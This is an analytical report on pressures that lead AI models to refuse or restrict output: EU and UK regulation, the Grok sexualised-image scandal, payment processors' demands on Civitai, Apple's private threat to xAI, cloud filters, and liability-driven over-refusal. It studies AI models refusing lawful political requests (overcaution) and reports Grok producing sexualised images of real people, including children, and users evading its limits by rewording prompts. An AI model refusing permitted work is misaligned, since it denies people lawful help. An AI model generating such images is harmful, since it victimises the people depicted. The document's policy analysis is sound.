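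That fine is weak evidence of censorship, because the Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks rather than to anything people had posted. It considered the checkmarks a deceptive design that exposed users to scams. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, deals with fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission faults Meta for assessing the risk poorly and doing too little about it, and suggests verifying advertisers' identities and making scams easier to report.

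Neither case required a company to suppress an opinion. But fraud is an easy subject for a regulator because hardly anyone defends it. The Commission has yet to decide how much political misinformation a chatbot can produce before its developer is judged to have failed to reduce a risk. A vague answer would encourage OpenAI to refuse more requests.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok, xAI's chatbot, alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users wrote short prompts to make Grok undress children in images, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt. Because Grok replied publicly on X, a single request could both create an image and publish it.

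Estimates of the scale measure different things. Researchers cited by Bloomberg counted up to 6,700 undressed images an hour, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. That category includes swimwear pictures, many of which would be lawful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were at least 23,000 images of children, according to Vergnolle. The group extrapolated from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower.

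Other companies' image generators had safeguards against such requests, but Grok's apparently had none. Taylor Wessing links the surge to a "spicy mode" that xAI had introduced. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the team responsible for preventing major harms at Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA without mentioning Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

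X at first kept image editing available to paying subscribers, which Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, called an insult. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, a restriction that also applied to subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and both restored access after receiving assurances. Apple threatened to remove the app from its store. These pressures came within days of one another, so it is hard to say which of them changed Grok.

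### The inquiries into X and Grok

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social networks to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to remove such content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site or payment companies to stop serving it.

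The Act covers much less of what a chatbot does. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it does not regulate a chatbot that lets people talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate how Grok's images were shared on X, but it could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography.

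By October Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator then set aside its questions about children's access and concentrated on illegal content. As of 14 October it had not issued a provisional finding against X, though it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok was still sexualising pictures of people even when users said those people had not consented.

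On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own inquiry into how X deployed Grok and extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle thinks the Commission should rule that platforms must include integrated chatbots in their risk reports. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a third inquiry on 3 February to examine whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and had suitable safeguards.

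After nearly eleven months, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ruled on whether X broke the law, but X had changed Grok within days of the public outcry. The threat of an investigation seems to influence what a company makes its model refuse sooner than the result does.

### The bans on nudification tools

A new ban under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which forbids selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion rule covers child sexual abuse material. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

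The ban covers more than apps made to undress people. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material. These safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection. EU law therefore requires a guardrail for these images that most large developers had already built voluntarily.

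A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the result is unsurprising, since a large company with offices in Europe will obey sooner than an anonymous website.

Britain has also made it a crime, since 6 February, to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, adds offences aimed at the makers of AI image generators and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

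The Act also lets ministers make rules to reduce harm from "illegal AI-generated content". Such rules would close the gap that kept Ofcom from investigating the Grok app. Law firms disagree about whether the Act also makes it an offence to make or supply a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes this as a new offence, while RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), published six weeks after the Act became law, still treats it as a proposal.

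### Why opponents of speech control accept these rules

Even critics of refusals, such as Mchangama, accept that models should not make sexual images of children, or of real adults who have not consented. Both kinds of image have an identifiable victim. People can recognize the wrong without interpreting the speaker's opinions, and the ban applies regardless of the politics of the person pictured. Refusing to make these images also doesn't deprive users of information or arguments.

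This makes the Grok episode a poor test of whether regulation censors models. Someone can support Ofcom's inquiry and still object strongly if Ofcom tries to stop a chatbot from criticising immigration. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* reports that Musk nevertheless said the UK wanted to suppress free speech. That charge is more plausible against the possible remedy of blocking X than against the inquiry. Kendall publicly reminded xAI that the law includes a power to block services and promised to support Ofcom if it used that power. Blocking X would have cut off millions of people who had never asked Grok for anything. Ofcom said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

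The EU's consent rule could also lead developers to refuse lawful requests. An artist may have the subject's written permission for a realistic nude, but an image generator cannot check whether that permission is genuine, specific and informed. The simplest way to comply is to refuse every request for a realistic nude of an identifiable person, even when the person has consented. This loss is small compared with the harm the ban addresses.

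The new British power is harder to enforce without also blocking lawful speech, because illegal content in the UK includes speech that stirs up racial hatred. Whether words amount to that crime often depends on the speaker's intention and the audience. A chatbot asked to draft a speech about immigration has little information about either, so a developer facing penalties would probably make it refuse some lawful speeches along with the illegal ones. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argues on more practical grounds that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he considers too prescriptive already.

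Vergnolle, by contrast, questions whether the EU needed another ban when it had not finished enforcing the DSA against X. If regulators cannot act effectively against images of child abuse, where illegality is least in doubt, she sees little hope for more contested subjects such as disinformation. Critics of speech regulation might welcome weak enforcement against disinformation, but they should not want it to result from an abuse case going unpunished.

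### When an official objects to an answer

Complaints about political answers are closer to what most people mean by censorship. In February 2024 a user in India asked Google's Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts considered fascist. Its answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were more guarded. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer about Modi directly violated India's rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of its criminal law.

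Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on current events and politics. On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models in India. Within the next two weeks, Google announced that Gemini would decline many questions about India's coming general election. Two weeks after the advisory, following protests from the industry, the ministry withdrew the permission requirement.

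Chandrasekhar's complaint resembles Andrew Bailey's letters, since both officials treated an unflattering opinion as a breach of law. Chandrasekhar's threat was more serious, because his ministry regulated the companies and soon tried to make them ask permission. Google also responded quickly to the answer he complained about, which is clearer evidence of an effect than anything known about Bailey's letters.

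The limit on election questions is harder to attribute to India. Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would restrict such questions before the 2024 US election, and it later did so in other countries. The complaint may have hastened or widened the restriction in India, but Google also had its own commercial reason for it. Under the reasoning in *Murthy*, that independent motive would weaken the case for blaming the minister.

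Later objections varied in legal force. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on dozens of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. The order covered particular posts, which people could still identify afterwards, and did not tell xAI how to train its model. In the Oversight Board's test in March 2026, Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests to criticise Turkey's authorities, so the case doesn't seem to have made the model deferential to Erdoğan when users ask in English from outside Turkey.

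In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had found that chatbots steered users towards two parties unusually often, and it called on providers to prevent this use. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt compared the warning with Trump's campaign against "woke" AI. The comparison is unfair to the authority's motives, since it was responding to evidence of a real defect and not protecting a politician. It has some merit as a criticism of the remedy, because the authority wanted chatbots to refuse a lawful question that a voter may have good reasons to ask.

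In these cases, an official complained in public. A private call would leave no public trace. The Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to agencies, but they disclosed nothing useful about any such call.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model without complaining to anyone. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues report six studies of how this happens. They first compared models' answers in the languages of many countries. The answers were more favourable to a country's government when the country's media were less free and the user wrote in that country's language.

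A comparison of countries cannot establish a cause, because countries with controlled media also differ in wealth, in how many people write online and in what those people think. Waight and colleagues therefore examined China more closely. They searched a large training dataset and found news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They also found signs that commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from such material.

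The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave an open-weight model additional pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. The model then answered questions about China's leaders and political institutions more favourably. Because the researchers controlled the added training text, they could attribute the change to it. In the last two studies, they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive about China's leaders and institutions.

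The six studies make it likely that state media affect commercial models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Developers do not publish their full training data, so outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without state media and compare the results. Other Chinese text may also favour the government, partly because censors delete criticism. Any effect from that deletion would still be a result of state control, but through censorship rather than propaganda.

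Bladon and Bent's finding that most base models were close to neutral towards China could still be consistent with a strong influence from training data. They asked about clashes between countries, while Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions and compared languages. A model could be neutral on a border incident and still have learned flattering Chinese-language descriptions of the Communist Party.

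The Nature studies measure how favourable an answer is, not how often a model refuses, so they do not explain why Claude or Gemini declined requests for flyers against particular rulers. The same mechanism could contribute, though, if the training data repeatedly describes criticism of a ruler as a crime. Waight and colleagues worry that governments now have another reason to control the media, because this may also shape what AI models tell people.

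### One rule everywhere, or a rule for each country

If companies applied the strictest country's rule to everyone, Thai law could restrict what Australians write with AI. Whether a rule reaches everyone depends partly on where in the system a company applies it. A filter or system prompt can vary with the user's location. Training changes the model itself, so if a company serves the same model everywhere, any restriction it has trained in applies to users in every country.

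X used both worldwide and location-based limits during the Grok episode. In January 2026 it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. X could therefore limit a rule by location, but it chose a worldwide rule for the conduct that had caused most of the outrage.

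Whether a developer applies a country's rule worldwide probably depends on how much business it would lose by doing so. Images of child abuse are illegal almost everywhere and no respectable customer wants them, so a developer loses nothing by refusing them worldwide. A worldwide ban on insulting monarchs would annoy users in dozens of countries to satisfy a few governments. For such laws, filtering answers locally or leaving the market makes more commercial sense.

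The Oversight Board's results fit this account better than they fit a general policy of obeying the strictest law. Two models never refused to criticize a government, and Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize two kings but not Turkey's president. Gemini's refusals look like the result of an association learned in training, which Google may have spread to users in other countries without deciding to.

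Developers of open-weight models cannot limit a rule by location, because they cannot know where people will run downloaded copies. They have to train the restriction into every copy or leave it out and accept the legal risk. The influence of state media isn't limited by location either, because it depends on the language of the question. If the Nature findings hold for ordinary use, someone in Sydney who asks about China's leaders in Chinese will tend to get a more flattering answer than a neighbour who asks in English.

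## How payment networks, app stores and cloud hosts set limits

An AI company that obeys every law in the countries it serves may still have to restrict its models because another company demands it. Most AI services need card payments, app store listings and rented servers. A supplier of any of these can be an intermediary chokepoint, meaning that it can shut down a service by withdrawing and can therefore set conditions on what the model produces.

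### What the contracts allow

An AI company that sells credits for generating images usually accepts Visa cards through a contract with a payment processor such as Stripe, not with Visa itself. The processor works with a bank, and both must follow Visa's rules. Any of the three can refuse to serve the AI company. The company can look for another processor or bank, but few businesses can do without Visa and Mastercard.

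Intermediaries often don't have to justify withdrawing service. In 2018 PayPal closed the account of Gab, a social network popular with the far right. According to Bitcoinist, PayPal emailed Gab, citing its right to close an account "for any reason and at any time" and advising it to find another processor. A legislature that wanted to stop people paying for Gab would have had to pass a law and defend it in court, probably without success.

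The Verge (2018) reported that Apple and Google had kept Gab's app out of their stores, and that Microsoft had threatened to stop hosting the site unless it removed two antisemitic posts within 48 hours. Microsoft was judging individual posts, as a platform's own moderators would.

Payment companies can force changes across a whole site. Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* recalls that Visa and Mastercard cut off Pornhub in 2020 over allegations about its videos. Within days, Pornhub had removed millions of videos and tightened its checks on uploads. No court had ordered this. Pornhub probably deleted many lawful videos, since it can hardly have reviewed millions individually in that time.

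A business that depends on an intermediary may also feel bound by rules that the intermediary's staff have misstated. In August 2025 Stripe's staff told customers that its ban on adult content now covered everything related to LGBTQ+ people. Stripe apologised and said it had no such rule, according to GCN's *Irish company Stripe apologises*. A small bookshop that relied on the staff's statement would have had good reason to take down lawful books before Stripe corrected the mistake.

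### Civitai in 2025

Civitai is a popular website where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them. Many of the models are LoRAs, small add-on files that let an image generator depict a particular person, style or act. Users pay for pictures with a site currency called Buzz.

Civitai (2025) wrote in October 2025 that its dispute with payment processors began in January, when they told it to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. It said they did not ask for better moderation or a smaller amount of such content.

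In April, Civitai tried to compromise by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it also banned pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Civitai let models of real people stay, but made them harder to find and stopped their creators from earning money from them.

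Civitai's card processor dropped the site despite the April bans. On 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would stop on 23 May, and on 22 May it reported that the processor had pulled out a day early, without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explains that some payment companies label generative AI sites high risk, especially those that let users make adult content, "even when it's legal and moderated". When users asked why it was keeping the bans, Civitai replied that specialist processors for riskier businesses would not begin talks without them.

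Also on 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, whether a celebrity or a private individual. The ban covered even innocent pictures, such as fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the company had to remove this content to continue talks with specialist payment companies, and had to finish that week. It also cites new laws, including the US Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act.

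The laws explain much less of the ban than the payment companies do. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act three days earlier. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025), lawyers at Skadden, write in *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* that the act prohibits people from knowingly publishing intimate images of minors or of adults who have not consented, along with deepfakes intended to cause harm. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*, that duty began on 19 May 2026, a year after Civitai's ban. Under the act as these summaries describe it, a website would not have to delete a harmless drawing of Indiana Jones. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which might have covered some of the models, did not take effect until December 2026.

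Civitai did not name the processor in its announcements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the demand came from the processor's managers, its bank or a card network. Similarly, a chatbot's user cannot tell which layer produced a refusal.

### Real people and invented scenes

The models of real people had caused serious harm. Civitai had always banned non-consensual pornography, but *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users got around the rule. They downloaded one model of a person and another of a sex act, combined them on their own computers or on rented servers, and posted the results elsewhere. Most of the people depicted were film stars or minor internet celebrities, but some were private individuals. Civitai's rule about images could not stop this because the images never appeared on its site.

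Removing the models under pressure from payment companies made such images harder to produce, which Civitai's own policy had not done. In a Telegram group devoted to the images, one prolific creator complained of being "really" affected by the removal.

Civitai's ban on models of real people also removed a great deal that hurt nobody. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban covers public figures in any context, so someone making a flyer against the King of Thailand can no longer use Civitai to draw his face. A narrower rule might have kept models of politicians and required the subject's consent for everyone else, though users could have made pornography with those models too. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent,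 which might let some models return.

The April bans are harder to justify because they mostly cover invented scenes. A drawing of a hypnotised character has no victim, and a gun pointed at someone is a standard image in crime fiction. Most such pictures are lawful in the United States, although obscenity law may cover the most extreme sexual ones. People who want AI companies to protect real women from deepfakes can consistently oppose a ban on drawings of hypnosis. Civitai could not accept one demand and reject the other, because it needed the processors' approval for the whole site.

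The payment companies were right that adult content was a large part of Civitai's business, but estimates vary. A study described in Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* found that more than half of the requests users posted for others to fulfil were for sexually explicit material. Justin Maier, Civitai's founder, had earlier argued that less than 20 per cent of the site's content was "PG-13 or above". The first figure covers requests and the second covers the site's content, and people may mainly request what they can't easily find.

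### What happened after the cut-off

In May, Civitai expected to accept cards again within a month. It did not do so until October, and then only on Civitai Green, a separate site that uses Stripe and excludes adult content. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

The original site still allowed adult images, but people had to pay for them in less convenient ways, such as gift cards and cryptocurrency. Civitai also stopped users from paying for adult images with the free Buzz they earned through activity, partly because the payment processors required this. Lawful adult fiction therefore remained available, but getting it took more money or effort. This was milder than a ban, though it probably excluded many people who had used the site for free. Civitai was still operating in 2026, and Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* from that year also mention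 a site called civitai.red.

Users who left Civitai could not count on its competitors to allow the same content. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and generating images, said it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic content and depictions of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them. Some turned to Hugging Face, a general site for AI models, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted. Payment pressure was most effective on sites that relied on selling images to the public.

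### Apple's private threat to Grok

App stores can also change what a model will do. In January 2026, when X users were making sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to the heads of Apple and Google, asking them to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. The senators wrote that ignoring X's conduct would "make a mockery of your moderation practices" and undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that app stores are safer than downloading apps directly (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

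Apple privately pressured xAI but did not remove X or Grok from the App Store. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* summarises Apple's 30 January reply to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that both apps broke its guidelines against "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content and had demanded a moderation plan. It rejected an update from xAI because the changes "didn't go far enough". After reviewing further versions, it decided that X had largely solved its problem but Grok had not. It warned that it could remove Grok unless xAI made more changes, and approved a later version.

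According to The Next Web, Apple's demands explain why the limits xAI announced during those weeks seemed inconsistent. The demands may be part of the reason, but regulators in several countries were also pressing xAI. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the limits by rewording their prompts.

The public learned of Apple's threat only in April, when NBC News reported the letter and articles such as MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quoted it. Until then, anyone who noticed that Grok had begun to refuse these requests could reasonably have attributed the change to xAI or to regulators such as Ofcom, and testing the model would not have revealed Apple's part.

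Few people would defend the pictures that Apple objected to, but "upsetting" could describe much lawful speech, including a harsh flyer about a popular king. Article 19's three tests bind states, not Apple, but a rule that vague would fail the legality test. The senators' press release contrasted Apple and Google's inaction over Grok with their "speedy decisions" to remove apps that lawfully reported immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. One such app was Eyes Up, the subject of *Rosado*.

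### The attorneys general and the payment companies

On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. They asked how the companies identified sellers of such images, or of tools for making them, and how they stopped those sellers from taking payments. They also asked the companies to commit to doing more "to avoid being complicit" (State Attorneys General, 2025).

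They told the companies to actively look for these sellers instead of waiting for reports. As a precedent, they pointed out that payment companies had already withdrawn from other harmful businesses. They were also "glad to see" that some payment companies had acted against deepfakes, and one of the three articles they cited for this was about Civitai losing its card processor.

That example goes beyond the problem the attorneys general described. They were writing about real people who had not consented, while Civitai's processors had reportedly demanded an end to all adult content. The attorneys general may not have meant to endorse the wider demand, but a payment company reading the letter could conclude that officials would approve if it dropped a whole site, including its lawful fiction.

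### Were the officials persuading or threatening?

The attorneys general mostly tried to persuade, judging by the factors listed in *Vullo*. They "respectfully" requested answers and expressed respect for the companies' First Amendment rights. They accused no company of breaking a law and mentioned no penalty or deadline.

Some features of the letter, however, suggest a legal threat. Attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them under state consumer law, and a request from 47 of them is hard to ignore. A company's lawyers would also notice the word "complicit". Andrew Bailey signed the letter, but his own letters to AI companies a month earlier had named the law he might use and objected to lawful opinions, while the joint letter concerned images whose publication Congress had just made a crime. In Bambauer's view, informal pressure is easier to justify when the government could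 restrict the same thing directly. It could do so here, but not for any lawful content that a payment company also dropped.

The three senators had less power over Apple, since they could not fine or prosecute it. They did remind Apple that it had cited its store's safety in arguing against bills to increase competition between app stores, a pointed reminder from people who vote on bills. Still, urging a company to follow its own published rules is ordinary political argument.

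Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Apple in similar terms on 1 April 2026 about apps that undress people in photographs. He asked how many such apps Apple had found and what it had done about them, and said the answers would help him consider "appropriate legislative actions" (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026). A company might prefer to remove some apps before answering, but legislators need information before they write laws, so the letter is also weak evidence of coercion.

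Apple's message to xAI, by contrast, was plainly a threat, but Apple, as a private company, was free to make it. Officials can therefore lawfully persuade an intermediary, which can lawfully threaten an AI company, and the model may end up as restricted as if the officials had made the threat themselves. *Vullo* would apply only if the officials had coerced Apple. Even then, xAI would have trouble tracing Apple's threat to the officials, the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because Apple had its own guidelines and reasons to enforce them.

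The Grok case is therefore at most a doubtful example of censorship for people who call refusals censorship only when a government is behind them. Kreimer's theory of censorship by proxy describes the case better than the legal test, since the officials went to the company best able to make xAI give way. But Kreimer worried mainly that intermediaries would suppress lawful speech to avoid trouble, and most of what Apple wanted stopped was probably unlawful.

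### Cloud hosts

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud host, which runs the model on its own computers and charges for access. Google and Microsoft both offer filters for the models they host. In 2025 Microsoft's standard filter for OpenAI's models checked requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and graded each by severity. Customers could adjust the settings but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off completely. Google let customers set thresholds for similar categories but always blocked images of child sexual abuse.

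These filters sort text by subject and severity, not by opinion, but they may still affect political speech. OpenAI's moderation filter, for example, flagged pages about repression in China because they described violence. A human rights group that builds a chatbot on a hosted model might find that the chatbot won't summarise accounts of torture, although neither the group nor the model's developer wanted that.

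Both hosts also have terms of use that forbid customers from using a model for purposes such as exploiting children or helping people commit crimes, and the host can suspend a customer who breaks them. A business may therefore have to follow both the host's rules and the developer's usage policy, obeying the stricter one where they differ.

There are few documented cases of a cloud company dropping an AI service because of its content, and the clearest also involves Civitai. In late 2023, OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generator, stopped working with Civitai after 404 Media investigated abuse of the generator. Civitai had already begun to block prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Users complained about losing adult images, and Civitai soon told them that it had found a possible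 replacement for OctoML and that the images "could be back as soon as tomorrow".

Civitai later took about five months to restore card payments, and it restored them only for its site without adult content. Competition probably explains the difference. Any host with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, so a customer who loses one host can look for another. A business that depends on a closed model has fewer options, because only the developer and its chosen partners can supply it. Hosts may also drop customers without either side announcing it, so public cases could understate how often this happens.

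Developers can restrict hosts in turn. Stability AI, which created the image model Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reports that Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its generator on 30 July to comply. People who had already downloaded Stable Diffusion could still produce such images on their own computers, though the new policy might forbid it.

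### Why intermediaries refuse customers

Intermediaries have commercial reasons for caution that have little to do with disliking what people say. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has repeatedly sued payment processors for helping merchants defraud customers, so processors avoid merchants who look risky. Sites that sell adult content also tend to attract many disputed charges, because buyers sometimes deny a purchase after a spouse notices it.

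Payment companies also set limits to protect their reputations. Payment Expert notes that they already refuse whole industries, such as cannabis and online gambling, because of legal uncertainty, bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Campaigners have asked them to do more about AI. For Visa's 2026 shareholder meeting, the group Bowyer Research backed a proposal that the company report on how its payment systems might help people sell AI-generated child abuse material and deepfake pornography. Visa answered that its existing ban on illegal activity was enough.

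Payment companies also fear their own liability and have very little information to judge it by. A payment for "digital content" doesn't show whether the customer received a landscape or an illegal deepfake. The law is less settled for sexual AI images of children who do not exist, since prosecutors rely partly on obscenity laws that have faced constitutional challenges. A processor could inspect every site it serves, at great expense, or refuse the whole category. Like the web hosts Kreimer described, it earns too little from any one site to make inspection worthwhile.

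These reasons are respectable, but they do not make the resulting limits editorial choices. Civitai publicly disagreed with rules it adopted, so those rules did not express its judgement about what was worth making. A payment company does not express an opinion by processing a card, either. The stronger defence is that a business may choose its customers, and most people accept that a processor may avoid pornography. However, Civitai says its processors demanded that it remove the content as a condition of service. If they did so to protect their own business, Messina would call it censorship, whether or not it was justified.

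### Fair access to banking

Officials disagreed about whether payment companies should drop more customers or fewer. On 7 August 2025, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote their letter, President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". In *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), the term covers restrictions that any financial company places on customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business activities that the company "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons".

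The order told federal banking regulators to stop using "reputation risk" when they supervise banks. This is the risk that the public will think badly of a bank because of its customers. Trump argued that regulators had used the idea to push banks away from lawful businesses. The order also required regulators to look for banks that had practised political debanking and take action against them, including fines where the law allowed.

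The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, reported that large banks had restricted lawful industries including oil exploration, firearms and adult entertainment. At least one had done so because it considered the activities "contrary to [the bank's] values". In October 2026 the agency again accused some of the largest banks of letting political concerns affect whom they served, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political ‘Debanking’* (2026).

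In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation turned part of the order into a binding rule. Under the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), the two agencies may no longer require or encourage a bank to drop a customer because of political views or constitutionally protected speech. The rule directly restricts a form of jawboning, and it goes further than *Vullo* because it covers encouragement as well as threats. But it binds only the two agencies, so a bank may still choose to drop an AI company, and state attorneys general may still write letters.

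Card networks and processors are mostly outside bank supervision, so the FTC approached them separately. On 26 March 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe, none of which is a bank (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC (2026) told Visa that it might violate consumer protection law, and face an investigation, if it cut off customers in ways that broke its own terms or were otherwise unfair. Ferguson focused on people who lose services because of their political or religious views. According to Payments Dive, the agency did not accuse the companies of any specific violation.

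Ferguson came closer to coercion, by the usual factors, than the attorneys general had. He leads an agency with authority over these companies, named the law he might enforce and mentioned the consequences. But he wanted the companies to serve more speakers, not to silence any. A payment company would also struggle to claim to be exercising editorial judgement, for much the same reason that the shopping mall could not object to leafleting.

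The new policies would help an AI company most if a bank or processor dropped it because its chatbot leaned left or right. They would help a site such as Civitai much less, because a processor can say it avoids AI-generated adult content due to fraud or legal risk, and the order covers lawful businesses only when the motive is political. Ferguson's warning would not help much either if the processor's published terms already prohibit such content, since the site could hardly have expected to sell it. Two months after Trump signed the order, Civitai still could not take card payments for adult images.

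## How liability rewards restricting in advance

Payment companies avoid risky merchants partly because courts might hold them liable for what those merchants sell. AI developers have the same worry about their models' answers. A court may make a developer pay damages when an answer hurts someone, but rarely when a refusal does. A developer can therefore have good financial reasons to refuse lawful requests even if no official, bank or app store has ever contacted it.

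### Collateral censorship

Collateral censorship occurs when a firm suppresses other people's lawful speech because it fears liability for it. Jack Balkin described the problem in 1999, and *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) explains when it arises. Suppose the operator of a message board is liable for defamatory posts. The operator can't investigate every accusation against a company, so it deletes them all, including a whistleblower's true report.

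Wu worries that the operator deletes posts their authors would have been willing to defend. An author may want to warn others, build a reputation or take revenge, and often knows at first hand whether an accusation is true. The operator has none of these motives, knows less, has to decide faster and loses almost no advertising income when one post disappears. Authors also keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, but Wu treats that as a separate problem, which legislators or courts can solve by changing what the law punishes.

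AI developers don't fit neatly into this theory. Wu thinks original speakers should face ordinary liability, and a developer looks like an original speaker because its model composes its own text. But Wu identifies speakers by their incentives, not by who composed the words, and a developer's incentives are much like the message board's, since the developer has little at stake in any single answer. The user wants the answer but has no practical way to take over the legal risk.

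A lawsuit against a developer also combines Balkin's two kinds of speech regulation. In *Old School/New School Speech Regulation*, Balkin (2014) counts civil damages against speakers and publishers among the old methods. But when a developer responds by restricting its model, its users lose speech, as they would under the new methods if a government pressed the company to block them.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

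A firm that cares only about money will answer a request if the gain from answering exceeds the chance of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. Answering would earn the firm $0.002, but it carries a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $5 million harm for which the firm must pay. The expected cost is $0.50, or 250 times what the firm would earn, so the firm refuses. But the answer is worth $1 to the user. Including the firm's gain, answering would bring $1.002 of benefit against $0.50 of expected harm, so refusing leaves people worse off by about 50 cents.

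If the answer is worth only $0.10 to the user, perhaps because the same information is on the packet, the total benefit is $0.102. The expected harm is still $0.50, so refusing is right. The firm's calculation leaves out the user's benefit, so the firm refuses in both cases, even though refusing is right only in this one.

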